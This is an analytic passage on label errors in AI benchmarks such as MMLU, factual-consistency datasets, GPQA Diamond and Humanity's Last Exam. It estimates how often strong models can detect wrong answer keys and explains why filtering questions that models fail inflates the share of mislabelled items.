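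The models could have done better by comparing their own answers with the key. In college chemistry, GPT-4o contradicted the key on 17 of the 25 faulty questions when it answered them without seeing the key. When it checked the questions with the key, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it flagged nine, of which five were faulty. A plain instruction worked better in this subject but still caught fewer than 17. Flagging every question on which GPT-4o's own answer differed from the key would have caught all 17, with 22 false alarms where GPT-4o was wrong about a sound question, and would have raised the F2 score from 23 to 61.

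There was no such difference in virology, where GPT-4o flagged 41 of the 57 faulty questions with the same kind of prompt and had contradicted the key on 40. One plausible reason is that a model needs some confidence to overrule a key. Many of the virology errors are glaring, while in chemistry GPT-4o got 29% of the sound questions wrong, so low confidence was justified there.

Later audits have relied more on models' own answers:

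- Truong and colleagues showed OpenAI's o1 each question and its key along with several models' answers. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, its flags had a precision of 98%. Nearly all the faults there were grading problems, which are easier to see than a wrong fact.
- Land and Bikel ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label. Of the 200 most suspicious, 91.5% were mislabelled, and their more elaborate statistical method raised this to 95%. As in the rest of their audit, GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts.
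- Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 choose its own answer to each of 612 medical questions before rating the key. It flagged 136, and 125 of the flags survived a second pass.

The medical audit also separates wrong keys from other faults. It included 445 questions on which four leading models had disagreed. Of the 60 flags that survived among these questions, 39 were for ambiguity, 15 for an equally defensible alternative, four for wrong keys and two for outdated keys. Wrong keys affected about 1% of these questions and, as in MMLU, were a small share of the faults.

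Claude's verdicts were quite different on the 94 questions that all twelve tested models missed and at least eight answered the same way. Its flag was upheld on 59 of them, and on 45 it had independently chosen the same answer as the other models. These 45 are good candidates for detectable errors, but they are unconfirmed because clinicians have not yet reviewed the flags and the models may share a mistake.

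None of these audits' results can be compared directly with the 41.9 from 2024, because they use different questions and measures. They do show that a short list of suspicious labels can now be very accurate. It is less clear how many errors such lists miss. The warning signs in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* missed most of the known flaws, but they did not include a strong model's verdict.

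### Memorised wrong answers

A model that has memorised a wrong key agrees with the label, so no method based on disagreement can find the error.

In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found possible signs that some models had seen the questions before. These models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The researchers reason that a model shouldn't give the key's answer to a faulty question unless it has seen that question before. Palmyra X v3, a model from the company Writer, matched the key on 65% of the sound law questions and, by subtraction, on 15 of the 18 faulty ones.

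The error types weaken this argument. Only two of the 18 faulty law questions have a wrong key, and 11 have several correct options, so a model can match the key by applying the law, without having memorised the answers. The law questions also depend on an unstated assumption that US law applies, and a model that makes the same assumption will tend to reach the same answer. In formal logic, nine of the 13 faulty questions have several correct options and only one has a wrong key. The key for one of them marks (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* as right and *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C* as wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

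*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also found evidence that models have memorised MMLU. It tested whether six frontier models could fill in missing parts of MMLU questions, and classed an average of 72.5% of the sampled questions as memorised, against a random baseline of 5%. Some of these cases rest on partial matches, which a capable model might produce by guessing well, so the true share could be well below 72.5%.

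A model can memorise a question without memorising its answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found one MMLU question online together with its answer, and another on a page with neither the options nor the answer. If the students copied an answer wrongly, a model that memorised the answer from the original website has the right one, which helps it detect the wrong label. If the website was wrong, or the model learned from a copy of MMLU, the memorised answer matches the wrong label and hides the error.

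Harmful memorisation should be easiest to detect in questions with wrong keys, and college chemistry has 21 of them. If GPT-4o had been wrong on 29% of these, as it was on the sound questions, and had chosen among the wrong options at random, it would have matched about two of the wrong keys. It matched at least four. Memorisation could explain the difference, but the numbers are small and some wrong options are more tempting than others. GPT-4 Turbo matched the key on only two of the 25 faulty chemistry questions, and none of the ten models tested matched it on more than nine. In this subject, memorised keys can therefore have hidden only a minority of the wrong labels from the models of 2024.

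## Crowdsourced labels of factual consistency

Wrong labels are much more common in datasets of factual consistency, where people usually judged each item themselves, than in MMLU, where most wrong labels are copying mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found that language models were right and the label was wrong on 6% to 21% of the items in four factual consistency datasets. Few studies measure this share, *d*, so directly. The task has only two possible answers, and experts reviewed every disagreement between models and labels without seeing what either had answered.

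### The task and the datasets

Each item pairs a source with a second text, and the label records whether the second text agrees with the source. One source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016. The second text, "She is the nominee in 2016", is labeled "inconsistent", although the source supports it. The models assigned a 98% probability to "consistent", and the experts also judged the text consistent.

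Nahum and colleagues took their datasets from TRUE, a collection that converts eleven datasets to this yes/no format:

- MNBM contains machine-written summaries of news articles. Three annotators, trained in two pilot studies, decided each label by majority vote.
- BEGIN contains chatbot replies that are supposed to rest on a given passage, usually from Wikipedia. Three trained annotators voted here too.
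- VitaminC contains claims about Wikipedia sentences from before or after an edit. People mostly wrote the claims to fit or contradict the evidence, so the label came with the claim.
- PAWS contains sentence pairs that a program made by swapping words or by translating a sentence and then translating it back. Five people judged whether the two sentences were paraphrases.

Many of these labels therefore come from trained annotators, not from anonymous online workers.

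The researchers drew 160 test items from each dataset. They tried four models, but according to an appendix, the main results come from only two, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, each with four differently worded prompts. They averaged the eight probabilities, took the more probable answer as the ensemble's, and used its average probability as the ensemble's confidence.

Two experts then judged every item on which the ensemble and the label differed. They knew that one side had to be wrong, but not which. They worked separately at first and agreed on 76% of the items, then discussed the others and reached 93%. (These agreement figures cover 222 items, although the published disagreement rates imply only 182 disputes.)

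### More accurate than the labels on one dataset

The percentages in the paper translate into these counts:

| Dataset (160 items each) | Disagreements | Label wrong, ensemble right (*d*) | Label right, ensemble wrong (*f*) | Confirmation rate | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 63 (39.4%) | 27 (16.9%) | 36 | 43% | −6 points |
| BEGIN | 55 (34.4%) | 34 (21.2%) | 21 | 62% | +8 points |
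| VitaminC | 28 (17.5%) | 13 (8.1%) | 15 | 46% | −1 point |
| PAWS | 36 (22.5%) | 10 (6.2%) | 26 | 28% | −10 points |

The formula for yes/no labels gives the gap in the last column as 2*d* minus the disagreement rate. For BEGIN, the gap is 2 × 21.2 − 34.4 = 8 points.

The ensemble was more accurate than the labels only on BEGIN, where the labels were wrong in 34 disputes and the ensemble in 21. That difference is uncertain, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten if the two were equally accurate. The evidence that the ensemble was less accurate on PAWS is stronger. It was wrong in 26 disputes there and the labels in 10, a split that would occur only about one time in a hundred under the same assumption. Over all 640 items, the labels were wrong in 84 disputes and the ensemble in 98.

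The ensemble exposed ten wrong labels even on PAWS, where it was 10 points less accurate than the labels. In one of those items, the source says that David was born "with his twin Charles", and the second text changes this to "his twin father Charles", but the label is "consistent". Spotting the extra word takes attention more than knowledge, so even a weaker reader will sometimes catch a mistake like this that a better one missed.

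The estimates are rough because they rest on only 160 items per dataset. Nahum and colleagues use the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals to calculate that *d* in the full datasets is at least 15.8% for BEGIN, 11.6% for MNBM, 4.4% for VitaminC and 3.0% for PAWS.

### Confidence

The experts judged more of the disputed labels right than wrong, so replacing every disputed label with the ensemble's answer would have made the data slightly worse. The ensemble's confidence helps to identify which disputed labels are wrong. When it was more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. When its confidence was low, the experts agreed with most of the disputed labels but still found some errors.

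However, a high threshold misses many errors. If it selected the most confident fifth of the 182 disputes (about 36 items) and two thirds of those labels were wrong, it would find about 24 of the 84 errors. One error that a 95% threshold misses involves a 15-year-old who drove a tractor "as a taxi for his drunk mates". The summary says he was driving a taxi, and the label is "consistent". The ensemble disagreed with the label, but with only 81% confidence.

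The relation between confidence and accuracy also varied by model. The experts' agreement with Llama 3 rose clearly with the model's confidence, while their agreement with Mistral rose much less. Adding models and prompts to the ensemble improved error detection and made it more stable.

### How well crowdworkers, experts and models agreed

Nahum and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 400 of the items, with three workers per item. These workers were not involved in the original labeling. They needed at least 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, but no special training.

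Their agreement was barely better than chance. The usual measure is Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Group | Kappa | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0.07 | 400 items |
| Experts before discussion | 0.49 | Reviewed items |
| Experts after discussion | 0.85 | Reviewed items |
| GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.71 | All 640 |
| PaLM 2 with four prompts | 0.75 | All 640 |
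| Four different models | 0.52 | All 640 |

The workers did this poorly even though the researchers had rejected 49% of all submissions, often because the written explanation was meaningless or copied. Workers tended to overlook inconsistencies. Of the items that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and corrected labels. Workers who completed more items did better, but most stopped after a few.

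The kappas for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 measure each model's agreement with itself under different prompts, so a model that repeated the same mistakes under every prompt would score 1. These kappas look close to the experts', but the kappa among four different models is a fairer comparison with a group of people. The experts also had a harder task, because they saw mainly disputed items. On those items, the four models' kappa fell to 0.39, below the experts' 0.49 before discussion.

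The original annotators were far more consistent than the Mechanical Turk workers. The MNBM, BEGIN and VitaminC papers reported agreement of about 0.7 on kappa or a similar measure. The 6% to 21% therefore comes from fairly careful labelling, and labels from untrained workers would probably have been much worse.

### Effects on training and test scores

Nahum and colleagues tested whether the ensemble could improve training data without human help. They took other items from the same four datasets and, where the ensemble confidently contradicted a label, either removed the item or reversed the label. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the result. The best versions of the changed data improved DeBERTa's ROC AUC by up to 4%. ROC AUC is the probability that a model rates a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one.

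Removing or reversing the same number of randomly chosen labels did not produce such a gain, so the benefit came from the choice of items. At high confidence, reversing labels worked better than removing items, probably because it kept the training set at full size. Lower thresholds worked less well, as expected, because the ensemble is usually wrong when it disagrees with a label at low confidence.

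Correcting the test labels had a larger effect, raising GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The method itself produced part of this rise, because the experts could change a label only where the ensemble had contradicted it. The ensemble's own score therefore had to rise by exactly *d*, which is 13 points across the four datasets.

A version of DeBERTa trained on the uncorrected labels fell from second to eighth place among nine models. Of the wrong test labels, 58% were "inconsistent" where the right answer was "consistent", but DeBERTa answered "consistent" on only 36% of those items. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the flawed training labels to answer "consistent" too rarely.

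### Mistakes by the experts and errors nobody reviewed

The two experts co-wrote the paper, so they had an obvious interest in finding label errors. But they didn't see the labels or the models' answers, which removes most of this concern because they couldn't tell which verdict would favour the models.

Their random mistakes would also matter little. They disagreed on 24% of the items before discussion, so each was wrong on about 14% if they erred independently and equally often. Mistaken verdicts move some items from *d* to *f* and others from *f* to *d*, which partly cancels out. Even if 14% of the final verdicts were wrong, the corrected *d* would be 23% instead of 21% for BEGIN, and 4% instead of 6% for PAWS.

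A systematic difference in standards would be a bigger problem. The PAWS annotators judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, while the experts judged whether one was consistent with the other. A sentence can follow from another without being a paraphrase of it, so some of the ten "errors" in PAWS may be correct answers to the original question.

Nobody reviewed the 458 items on which the ensemble and the label agreed. This doesn't affect *d*, but it makes the estimate of the total label error rate too low. If the ensemble and the label erred independently, then *a* × *b* = *d* × *f*, and both would be wrong on about 3% of the items. The total label error rate would then be 16% instead of 13%, and correlated errors would raise it further.

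Shared errors are likely, because inconsistencies are easy to overlook. When the experts changed their minds during discussion, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one had seen a problem the other had missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in DeFacto, another dataset of summaries. The researchers checked possible errors suggested by a model and found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries labeled "consistent". In medical text, *Beyond Majority Vote* found that annotators on a first pass missed both major and minor errors that adjudicators later confirmed.

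### Repeats with newer models

Later studies have made similar comparisons with better models than GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which date from 2023. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave 1,749 items from fourteen fact-checking datasets to four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. At least one model contradicted the label on 40% of the items. The researchers screened the models' reasoning with three judging prompts, then reviewed the 344 items that passed. They found 117 wrong labels, 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous items.

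The wrong labels make up 6.7% of all items, near the bottom of Nahum and colleagues' range. This is probably an underestimate, since the screening dropped about half of the disputed items before anyone looked at them. But the reviewers read the models' reasoning, which may have persuaded them in some cases.

One of the ambiguous items depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the document doesn't explain. Seo and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, while Nahum and colleagues, in the earlier study, settled nearly all of theirs as consistent or inconsistent. Some of their 84 label errors may therefore be flawed questions on which two people happened to agree.

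The closest repeat is by Atasoy and colleagues, who used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two other datasets in the TRUE format. When both models contradicted the label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries, and in 87% of the reviewed cases on SummEval.

Results for each model can also be calculated from their percentages for QAGS-C. Gemini contradicted 29 labels and was judged correct on 21 of them, so its *d* was 8.9% and it was about 5.5 points more accurate than the labels. GPT-5 Mini was judged correct on 16 of the 33 labels it contradicted, so its *d* was 6.8% and it was about as accurate as the labels. This review was not blind, so the true figures may be less favourable to the models.

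A blind review confirmed an even higher share of a much stronger model's disagreements with the labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on HaluEval, which pairs each question with a correct answer and a "hallucinated" one that the evidence is not supposed to support. GPT-6 contradicted the label on 32 of 240 answers. A member of the team then reviewed every answer on which GPT-6 or a cheaper judging model had contradicted the label, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts.

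After the review, GPT-6 had four errors left. The published counts imply that it was right in 28 to 30 of its 32 disputes, so *d* was about 12% and the confirmation rate about 90%. GPT-6 was 98.3% accurate, 10 to 12 points better than the labels. However, HaluEval's labels come from how its creators built the answer pairs, and some "hallucinated" answers mean the same as the correct one. A careful annotator would have caught many of these, so the result is weaker evidence about human judgement than the figures for MNBM and BEGIN.

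### Consistency with a source and truth

The labels in all these datasets record whether a text agrees with a source, not whether it is true. A summary can be consistent while repeating an article's false claims, or inconsistent because it adds a true fact missing from the article. The labeller has all the necessary evidence in the source, whereas someone fact-checking an open-ended answer must first find it. The 6% to 21% therefore mainly measures how often labellers misread, and it can't be applied to labels that depend on what people know.

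Confusing the two standards can also create disagreements that look like label errors. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 model answers to short questions, and a human annotator marked those that contained a false claim. GPT-5.4 then judged the same answers under two sets of instructions. When told to count anything the short reference answer didn't support as a hallucination, it disagreed with the annotator on 385 answers (43%). In all but four of these, it had flagged an answer the annotator considered correct. When told to count only contradictions and false claims, it disagreed on 123 (14%).

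The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled 127 answers differently from the annotator under the first instructions and 112 under the second, so it interpreted the two sets of instructions in nearly the same way.

The same confusion could have affected Nahum and colleagues' ensemble, because only one of their four prompts told the models to ignore outside knowledge. With the other three, a model might accept a true statement that the source doesn't support. The blind review should have counted most such cases as model errors, which would raise the disagreement rate and *f* but leave *d* unchanged.

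## Non-experts answering expert questions: GPQA

When a question requires knowledge the labellers lack, most of their labels can be wrong even if they work hard. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled people from outside the relevant field chose the right answer 34% of the time, even with web access. If their answers were used as the labels, a model with 95% accuracy would be right and the label wrong on at least 61% of the questions. GPQA's actual answer key comes from specialists, and the best models of 2026 give a different answer on fewer than 5% of the questions in the most widely used subset.

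### How specialists and non-experts did

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its four-option questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks how far apart their energies must be for an experiment to distinguish them. Someone could find the relevant formula by searching, but only if they already knew that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy.

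Two other specialists in the same field and three skilled non-experts then tried to answer each question. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Their errors were therefore rarely careless, unlike many of those made by the Mechanical Turk workers in Nahum and colleagues' study.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as test material, gives the scores as 65% for the specialists and 34% for the non-experts. Random guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or pick an option at random, and *k* is the share of answers they know, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Under that assumption, the non-experts would have known about 12% of the answers after half an hour of searching, and the specialists about 53%. These are rough estimates, because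 people also rule out options and hold false beliefs.

The crowdworkers who tried MMLU scored about the same, at 34.5%. The similarity is a coincidence, because the crowdworkers were less skilled than GPQA's non-experts and many of their questions were much easier. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* estimates expert-level accuracy on MMLU at about 89.8%. This figure describes very good candidates rather than typical specialists, because it is based on exam scores at the 95th percentile, such as 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and on educated guesses where no such scores were available.

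A model can outdo labellers like these without being very accurate. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, about nine points above the crowdworkers. If their answers had been used as the labels, at least 9% of the questions would have had a wrong label and a correct answer from GPT-3.

### Why the specialists missed a third of the questions

When a specialist and the question's writer disagree, either the specialist has made a mistake or the question is faulty. One of GPQA's creators tried to separate the two in a blog post, *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?* The creators read all the specialists' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist had acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. A quarter of 35% is about 9 points, which raises the specialists' agreement with the key from 65% to 74%. The other 26% is the post's upper bound on the share of faulty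 questions. (*Sanity Checks* also gives the 74%, but explains it as the score after discounting flawed questions, which gets the calculation the wrong way round.)

This bound applies to the extended set, which contains every question the creators collected. The true share of faulty questions could be well below 26%, because specialists don't notice or admit all their mistakes. It could also be higher, because a specialist can match the key on a faulty question by luck. If specialists did so on a quarter of the faulty questions, a set with 35% faulty questions would produce the same 26% of unexplained disagreements.

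The 26% also includes ambiguous questions and questions with no correct option, and a faulty question can still be labeled with the answer a competent reader would choose. The post discusses a physics question that asks for the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state. Only processes that change a state have such operators, so the wording is wrong, and the post says that one of the formulas is wrong too. The second specialist pointed out the bad wording, but it stayed in because the creators allowed only one revision, after the first specialist's review. A physicist later told the post's author that the answer in the key was still identifiable because it met conditions that any valid answer must meet.

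### The Diamond subset

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to the post, a question qualified if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. In either case, most of the non-experts had to get it wrong.

The post puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and its author guesses that the true figure is near the top of that range. The guess depends on how often both specialists match the key on a faulty question. For a rough calculation, suppose that 26% of the extended set is faulty and that each specialist independently matches the key on a quarter of the faulty questions. To match the key on 65% of all questions, each specialist must have matched it on 79% of the sound ones. Both specialists would then match the key on 62% of the sound questions and 6% of the faulty ones,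 so only about 3% of the questions where both match it would be faulty.

The proportion of faulty questions is much higher if specialists tend to share the writer's misconceptions. If each specialist matches the key on half of the faulty questions, about 15% of the questions that pass are faulty. Requiring non-experts to fail doesn't help remove faulty questions, because people rarely choose the keyed answer when the key is wrong.

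Current scores suggest that few of Diamond's labels are wrong. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 1 September, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on Diamond because scores have levelled off near the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a higher score, 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Its answers differ from the key on about seven questions, so it can have detected errors in at most 3.7% of Diamond's labels.

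Two searches for suspicious labels found even fewer candidates than that limit allows:

- Land and Bikel applied their statistical method to 165 of the Diamond questions and flagged six, or 3.6%. They left these six unchecked because judging them requires a specialist. The strongest models may simply be drawn to the same wrong option.
- Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, ran seven models on Diamond. On average, each missed about 23 questions, but all seven chose the same answer against the key on only two. The researchers examined three questions by hand and found independent support for a wrong label in one. They warn against reading the number of flagged questions as an error rate.

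The best model could probably detect errors in about 0.5% to 3.7% of the labels in Diamond's own key. The lower figure is based on a single question out of 198.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an independent researcher's audit using DeepSeek models, gives a much higher estimate. It concludes that at least 26% of Diamond's questions, or about 51, are defective, counting factual errors, missing parameters and transcription mistakes. GPT-6 Astra contradicts the key on only seven questions, so it must match the key on at least 44 of the 51. This is possible if most of the defects are harmless, like the bad wording in the Kraus question, or if the model has memorised the key. Either way, 26% can't be the share of labels that a current model would show to be wrong.

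### Why a test with mistakes can still be useful

The post argues that faulty questions limit the highest meaningful score but leave lower scores informative. A rise from 40% to 60% on the extended set would reflect better knowledge of science, if models learn to answer the sound questions first. Above 74%, a model could improve partly by getting better at predicting the question writers' mistakes. The author expects this limit to be much higher for Diamond, because few of its questions should be faulty.

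Wang, Xue and colleagues' main experiment gives some support to this argument. They cut off models' reasoning partway through, then compared making the same model answer immediately with giving the last part of its reasoning to Jev, a cheap model that only chooses among options. Across five benchmarks, Jev was 4.1 percentage points more accurate. The difference was 4.4 points after the researchers removed 140 questions with suspicious labels, so these labels had little effect on the comparison.

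The top ten models on Vals AI's leaderboard all score between 93.2% and 95.5%, a range of fewer than five questions. Land and Bikel flagged six questions, and if several of those labels are wrong, the order of the top ten could depend on which models happen to match them. But GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and no plausible number of wrong labels could explain the 56-point rise since then.

### Non-experts' answers as labels

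GPQA used non-experts' answers to test its questions, but they can also show what would happen if people without the right expertise supplied the labels. Developers have a reason to use such people, because specialists are expensive and hard to recruit. GPQA cost about $120,000, and its specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average.

Suppose that a model is right on 95% of the questions and the labels are right on 34%. Then *d*, the share of detectable label errors, lies between the accuracy gap of 61% and the label error rate of 66%. The table gives the same limits for other labellers, treating every question as sound:

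| Source of the labels | Label accuracy | *d* for a model that is 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA non-experts with web access | 34% | 61% to 66% |
| MMLU crowdworkers | 34.5% | 60.5% to 65.5% |
| GPQA specialists, first answers | 65% | 30% to 35% |
| GPQA specialists, acknowledged mistakes corrected | 74% | 21% to 26% |

The figures for specialists are probably too high, because some of their disagreements with the key come from faulty questions. If, as in the calculation above, 26% of the questions are faulty and the specialists were right on 79% of the others, *d* for their first answers is at least 16% of the sound questions. Even so, a single specialist's answer would be a much worse label than GPQA's key, which the question's writer supplied and other specialists tested.

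The 61% combines the models' 95% accuracy on Diamond with the non-experts' 34% accuracy on a larger set of questions. Vals AI explains that Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so their accuracy there is at most 33.3%, and Artificial Analysis must be wrong to attribute the 34% to Diamond. The mismatch probably matters little. If 26% of the larger set is faulty and the non-experts matched the answer key on a quarter of those questions by chance, they were right on about 37% of the sound ones. A model that answered 95% of the sound questions correctly would then have a *d* of at least 58%.

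The choice of questions matters more. GPQA's question writers tried to write questions that non-experts would get wrong, and Diamond includes only questions on which the writers succeeded. A majority vote of the three non-experts would not be right on any Diamond question, because Diamond excludes every question that two or more of them answered correctly. A new group of equally skilled people would probably do better, since some of the original failures were bad luck. Non-experts with half an hour and a search engine would presumably do much better still on questions not selected for difficulty.

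Real labellers can also skip questions, while the accuracy figures treat every question as answered. If the non-experts knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest, they could in principle avoid mistakes by labelling only that 12%, but they would have to recognise when they were guessing. If they skipped a random half of their guesses, the share of questions with a wrong label would fall from 66% to 33%, but 59% of the labels they supplied would still be wrong.

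## Humanity's Last Exam: answers checked against the scientific literature

Humanity's Last Exam has far more wrong labels than MMLU, probably because its organisers accepted only questions that leading models appeared to get wrong. A question with a false label meets that condition whenever the models give the right answer. Estimates of the share of faulty answers in biology and chemistry range from 18% to 29%. Probably about one in ten of the exam's text-only questions had a wrong label and a right answer from GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025.

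### Questions that models had to get wrong

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built the exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice, with five or more options.

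Before a contributor could submit a question, several models, including GPT-4o and o1, had to attempt it. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be a lucky guess. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the contributor's own, which nobody else had checked yet.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave feedback on these questions, then worked with the organisers to narrow them to about 6,000 candidates. The final 2,500 came from this group, and the organisers kept other questions private.

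The reviewers mostly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. Each contributor had to supply a worked explanation of the answer, but reviewers did not have to verify it fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers recognised this weakness and offered rewards for error reports after the release.

Contributors had an incentive to write questions the models would fail. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. A contributor who had made an honest mistake in the answer would see the models fail and could easily conclude that the question was hard.

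### How the filter multiplies wrong labels

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them, or 5%. Assume all 50 pass the filter. If the models can solve half of the 950 correctly labeled questions, the filter removes 475 of these and keeps 475. The retained set then has 525 questions, of which 50, or 9.5%, have wrong labels.

If the models can solve 90% of the sound questions, only 95 of those remain. With the same 50 mistakes, the set now has 145 questions and 34% of its labels are wrong, although the contributors were no more careless than before.

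In general, if *e* is the share of submitted questions with wrong labels and *s* is the share of sound questions that the models solve, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

With *e* fixed at 5%, the result depends only on how good the models are:

| Sound questions the models solve | Wrong labels in the retained set |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
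| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

The models that did the filtering can detect most of these wrong labels. If mislabelled questions are as hard as the others, models that solve 90% of sound questions also correctly answer 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. So *d*, the share of questions with detectable label errors, is 45/145, or 31%. The models' measured score on this set is zero, because every question where their answer matched the label has been removed.

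The exam's own figures give a rough idea of how strong the effect was. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the filter. If each attempt was a different question and every wrong label passed, the filter made wrong labels 5.4 times as common. An error rate of 3.3% among the submissions would then become 18% among the questions that passed, and 5.4% would become 29%. Those starting rates are not much higher than the 1% to 3% that audits have found in ordinary datasets.

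The real multiplier could be smaller. Contributors could change a question and try again, so 70,000 attempts may represent far fewer questions. If there were 35,000, the multiplier would be 2.7. Some questions with wrong labels are also rejected because the models share a popular misconception with the contributor and give the same wrong answer. The later human reviews presumably removed some errors too. On the other hand, repeated attempts give a contributor more chances to introduce a mistake, and the contributor can stop revising once a mistake makes the models' answers look wrong.

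### FutureHouse's audit of biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, found many of the exam's biology and chemistry questions puzzling when it tried its agent on them. In 2025 it used the agent to compare the answers to 321 text-only questions with published research, and the agent flagged about 53% of them. After experts checked a sample of 150, the lab estimated that published evidence directly contradicts 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

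The agent therefore raised many false alarms. It flagged about 170 items, but only 93 answers (29% of 321) were contradicted. Even if it had found all 93, at least 77 of its flags, or 45%, would have been unjustified.

The margin of error also looks too small. FutureHouse describes the 3.7 points as a 95% confidence interval, but that is one standard error for a result of 29% in a simple random sample of 150. The 95% margin would be about 7 points, or about 5 after adjusting for the sample covering nearly half of the 321 items. A range of 24% to 34% is therefore more realistic, though it doesn't account for any mistakes by the experts.

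One disputed question asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampule punctured in a sterile environment, that is, the time limit for using the medicine inside. The label is one hour. In the rationale, the contributor grants that immediate use is best practice but argues that the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets the relevant standard, allows an hour.

FutureHouse looked up the standard and concluded that the one-hour limit covers single-dose vials but not ampules, whose contents must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. The lab also found a likely source of the mistake in material for a California pharmacy board meeting, where one slide can be read as applying the one-hour limit to ampules too.

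If that reading is correct, the label is wrong, and a model that answers "use it immediately" is marked wrong for a correct answer. But FutureHouse found that AI research tools often come across the slide and repeat the one-hour answer. A tool that relies on the slide makes the same mistake as the contributor, so web access can make a wrong label harder to detect.

Other disputed questions are flawed rather than mislabelled. One asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and its label is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objects that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it would probably be a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The label is defensible only if "noble gas" means an element in a certain column of the periodic table, whether or not it is a gas. FutureHouse blames questions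 like this on the rule that models had to fail each question, which it thinks encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers.

The 29% is thus an upper estimate of the label error rate in these subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* uses the looser phrase "incorrect or misleading", which doesn't distinguish a false answer from a badly chosen question.

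### The organisers' re-check

The organisers responded with a review of their own. They describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam's paper that appeared in the journal *Nature*. It contains three different rates, which are easy to confuse:

| Rate | Questions covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | The whole public set, estimated from samples | Expert disagreement after discussion with the question's author |
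| 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement under a review by several people |
| 25% | The same biology, chemistry and health questions | Disagreement by any one expert |
| 29% (FutureHouse) | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published evidence contradicts the answer |

The 15.4% comes from audits that the organisers carried out before the release. They paid students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. Organisers, authors and auditors discussed the suspected errors until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the audit on another 200. A sample of that size has a margin of about 5 points, so the 15.4% for all subjects and the 18% for biology, chemistry and health may not reflect any real difference between subjects. (The rate looks similar in physics, where *The Answer Is Not the Argument*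 (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers on 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions.)

Most of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from different counting rules. When the organisers counted every question on which at least one expert dissented, their rate rose to 25%. The remaining four points are within the margin of error of FutureHouse's sample, so the two reviews don't really conflict once they use similar rules.

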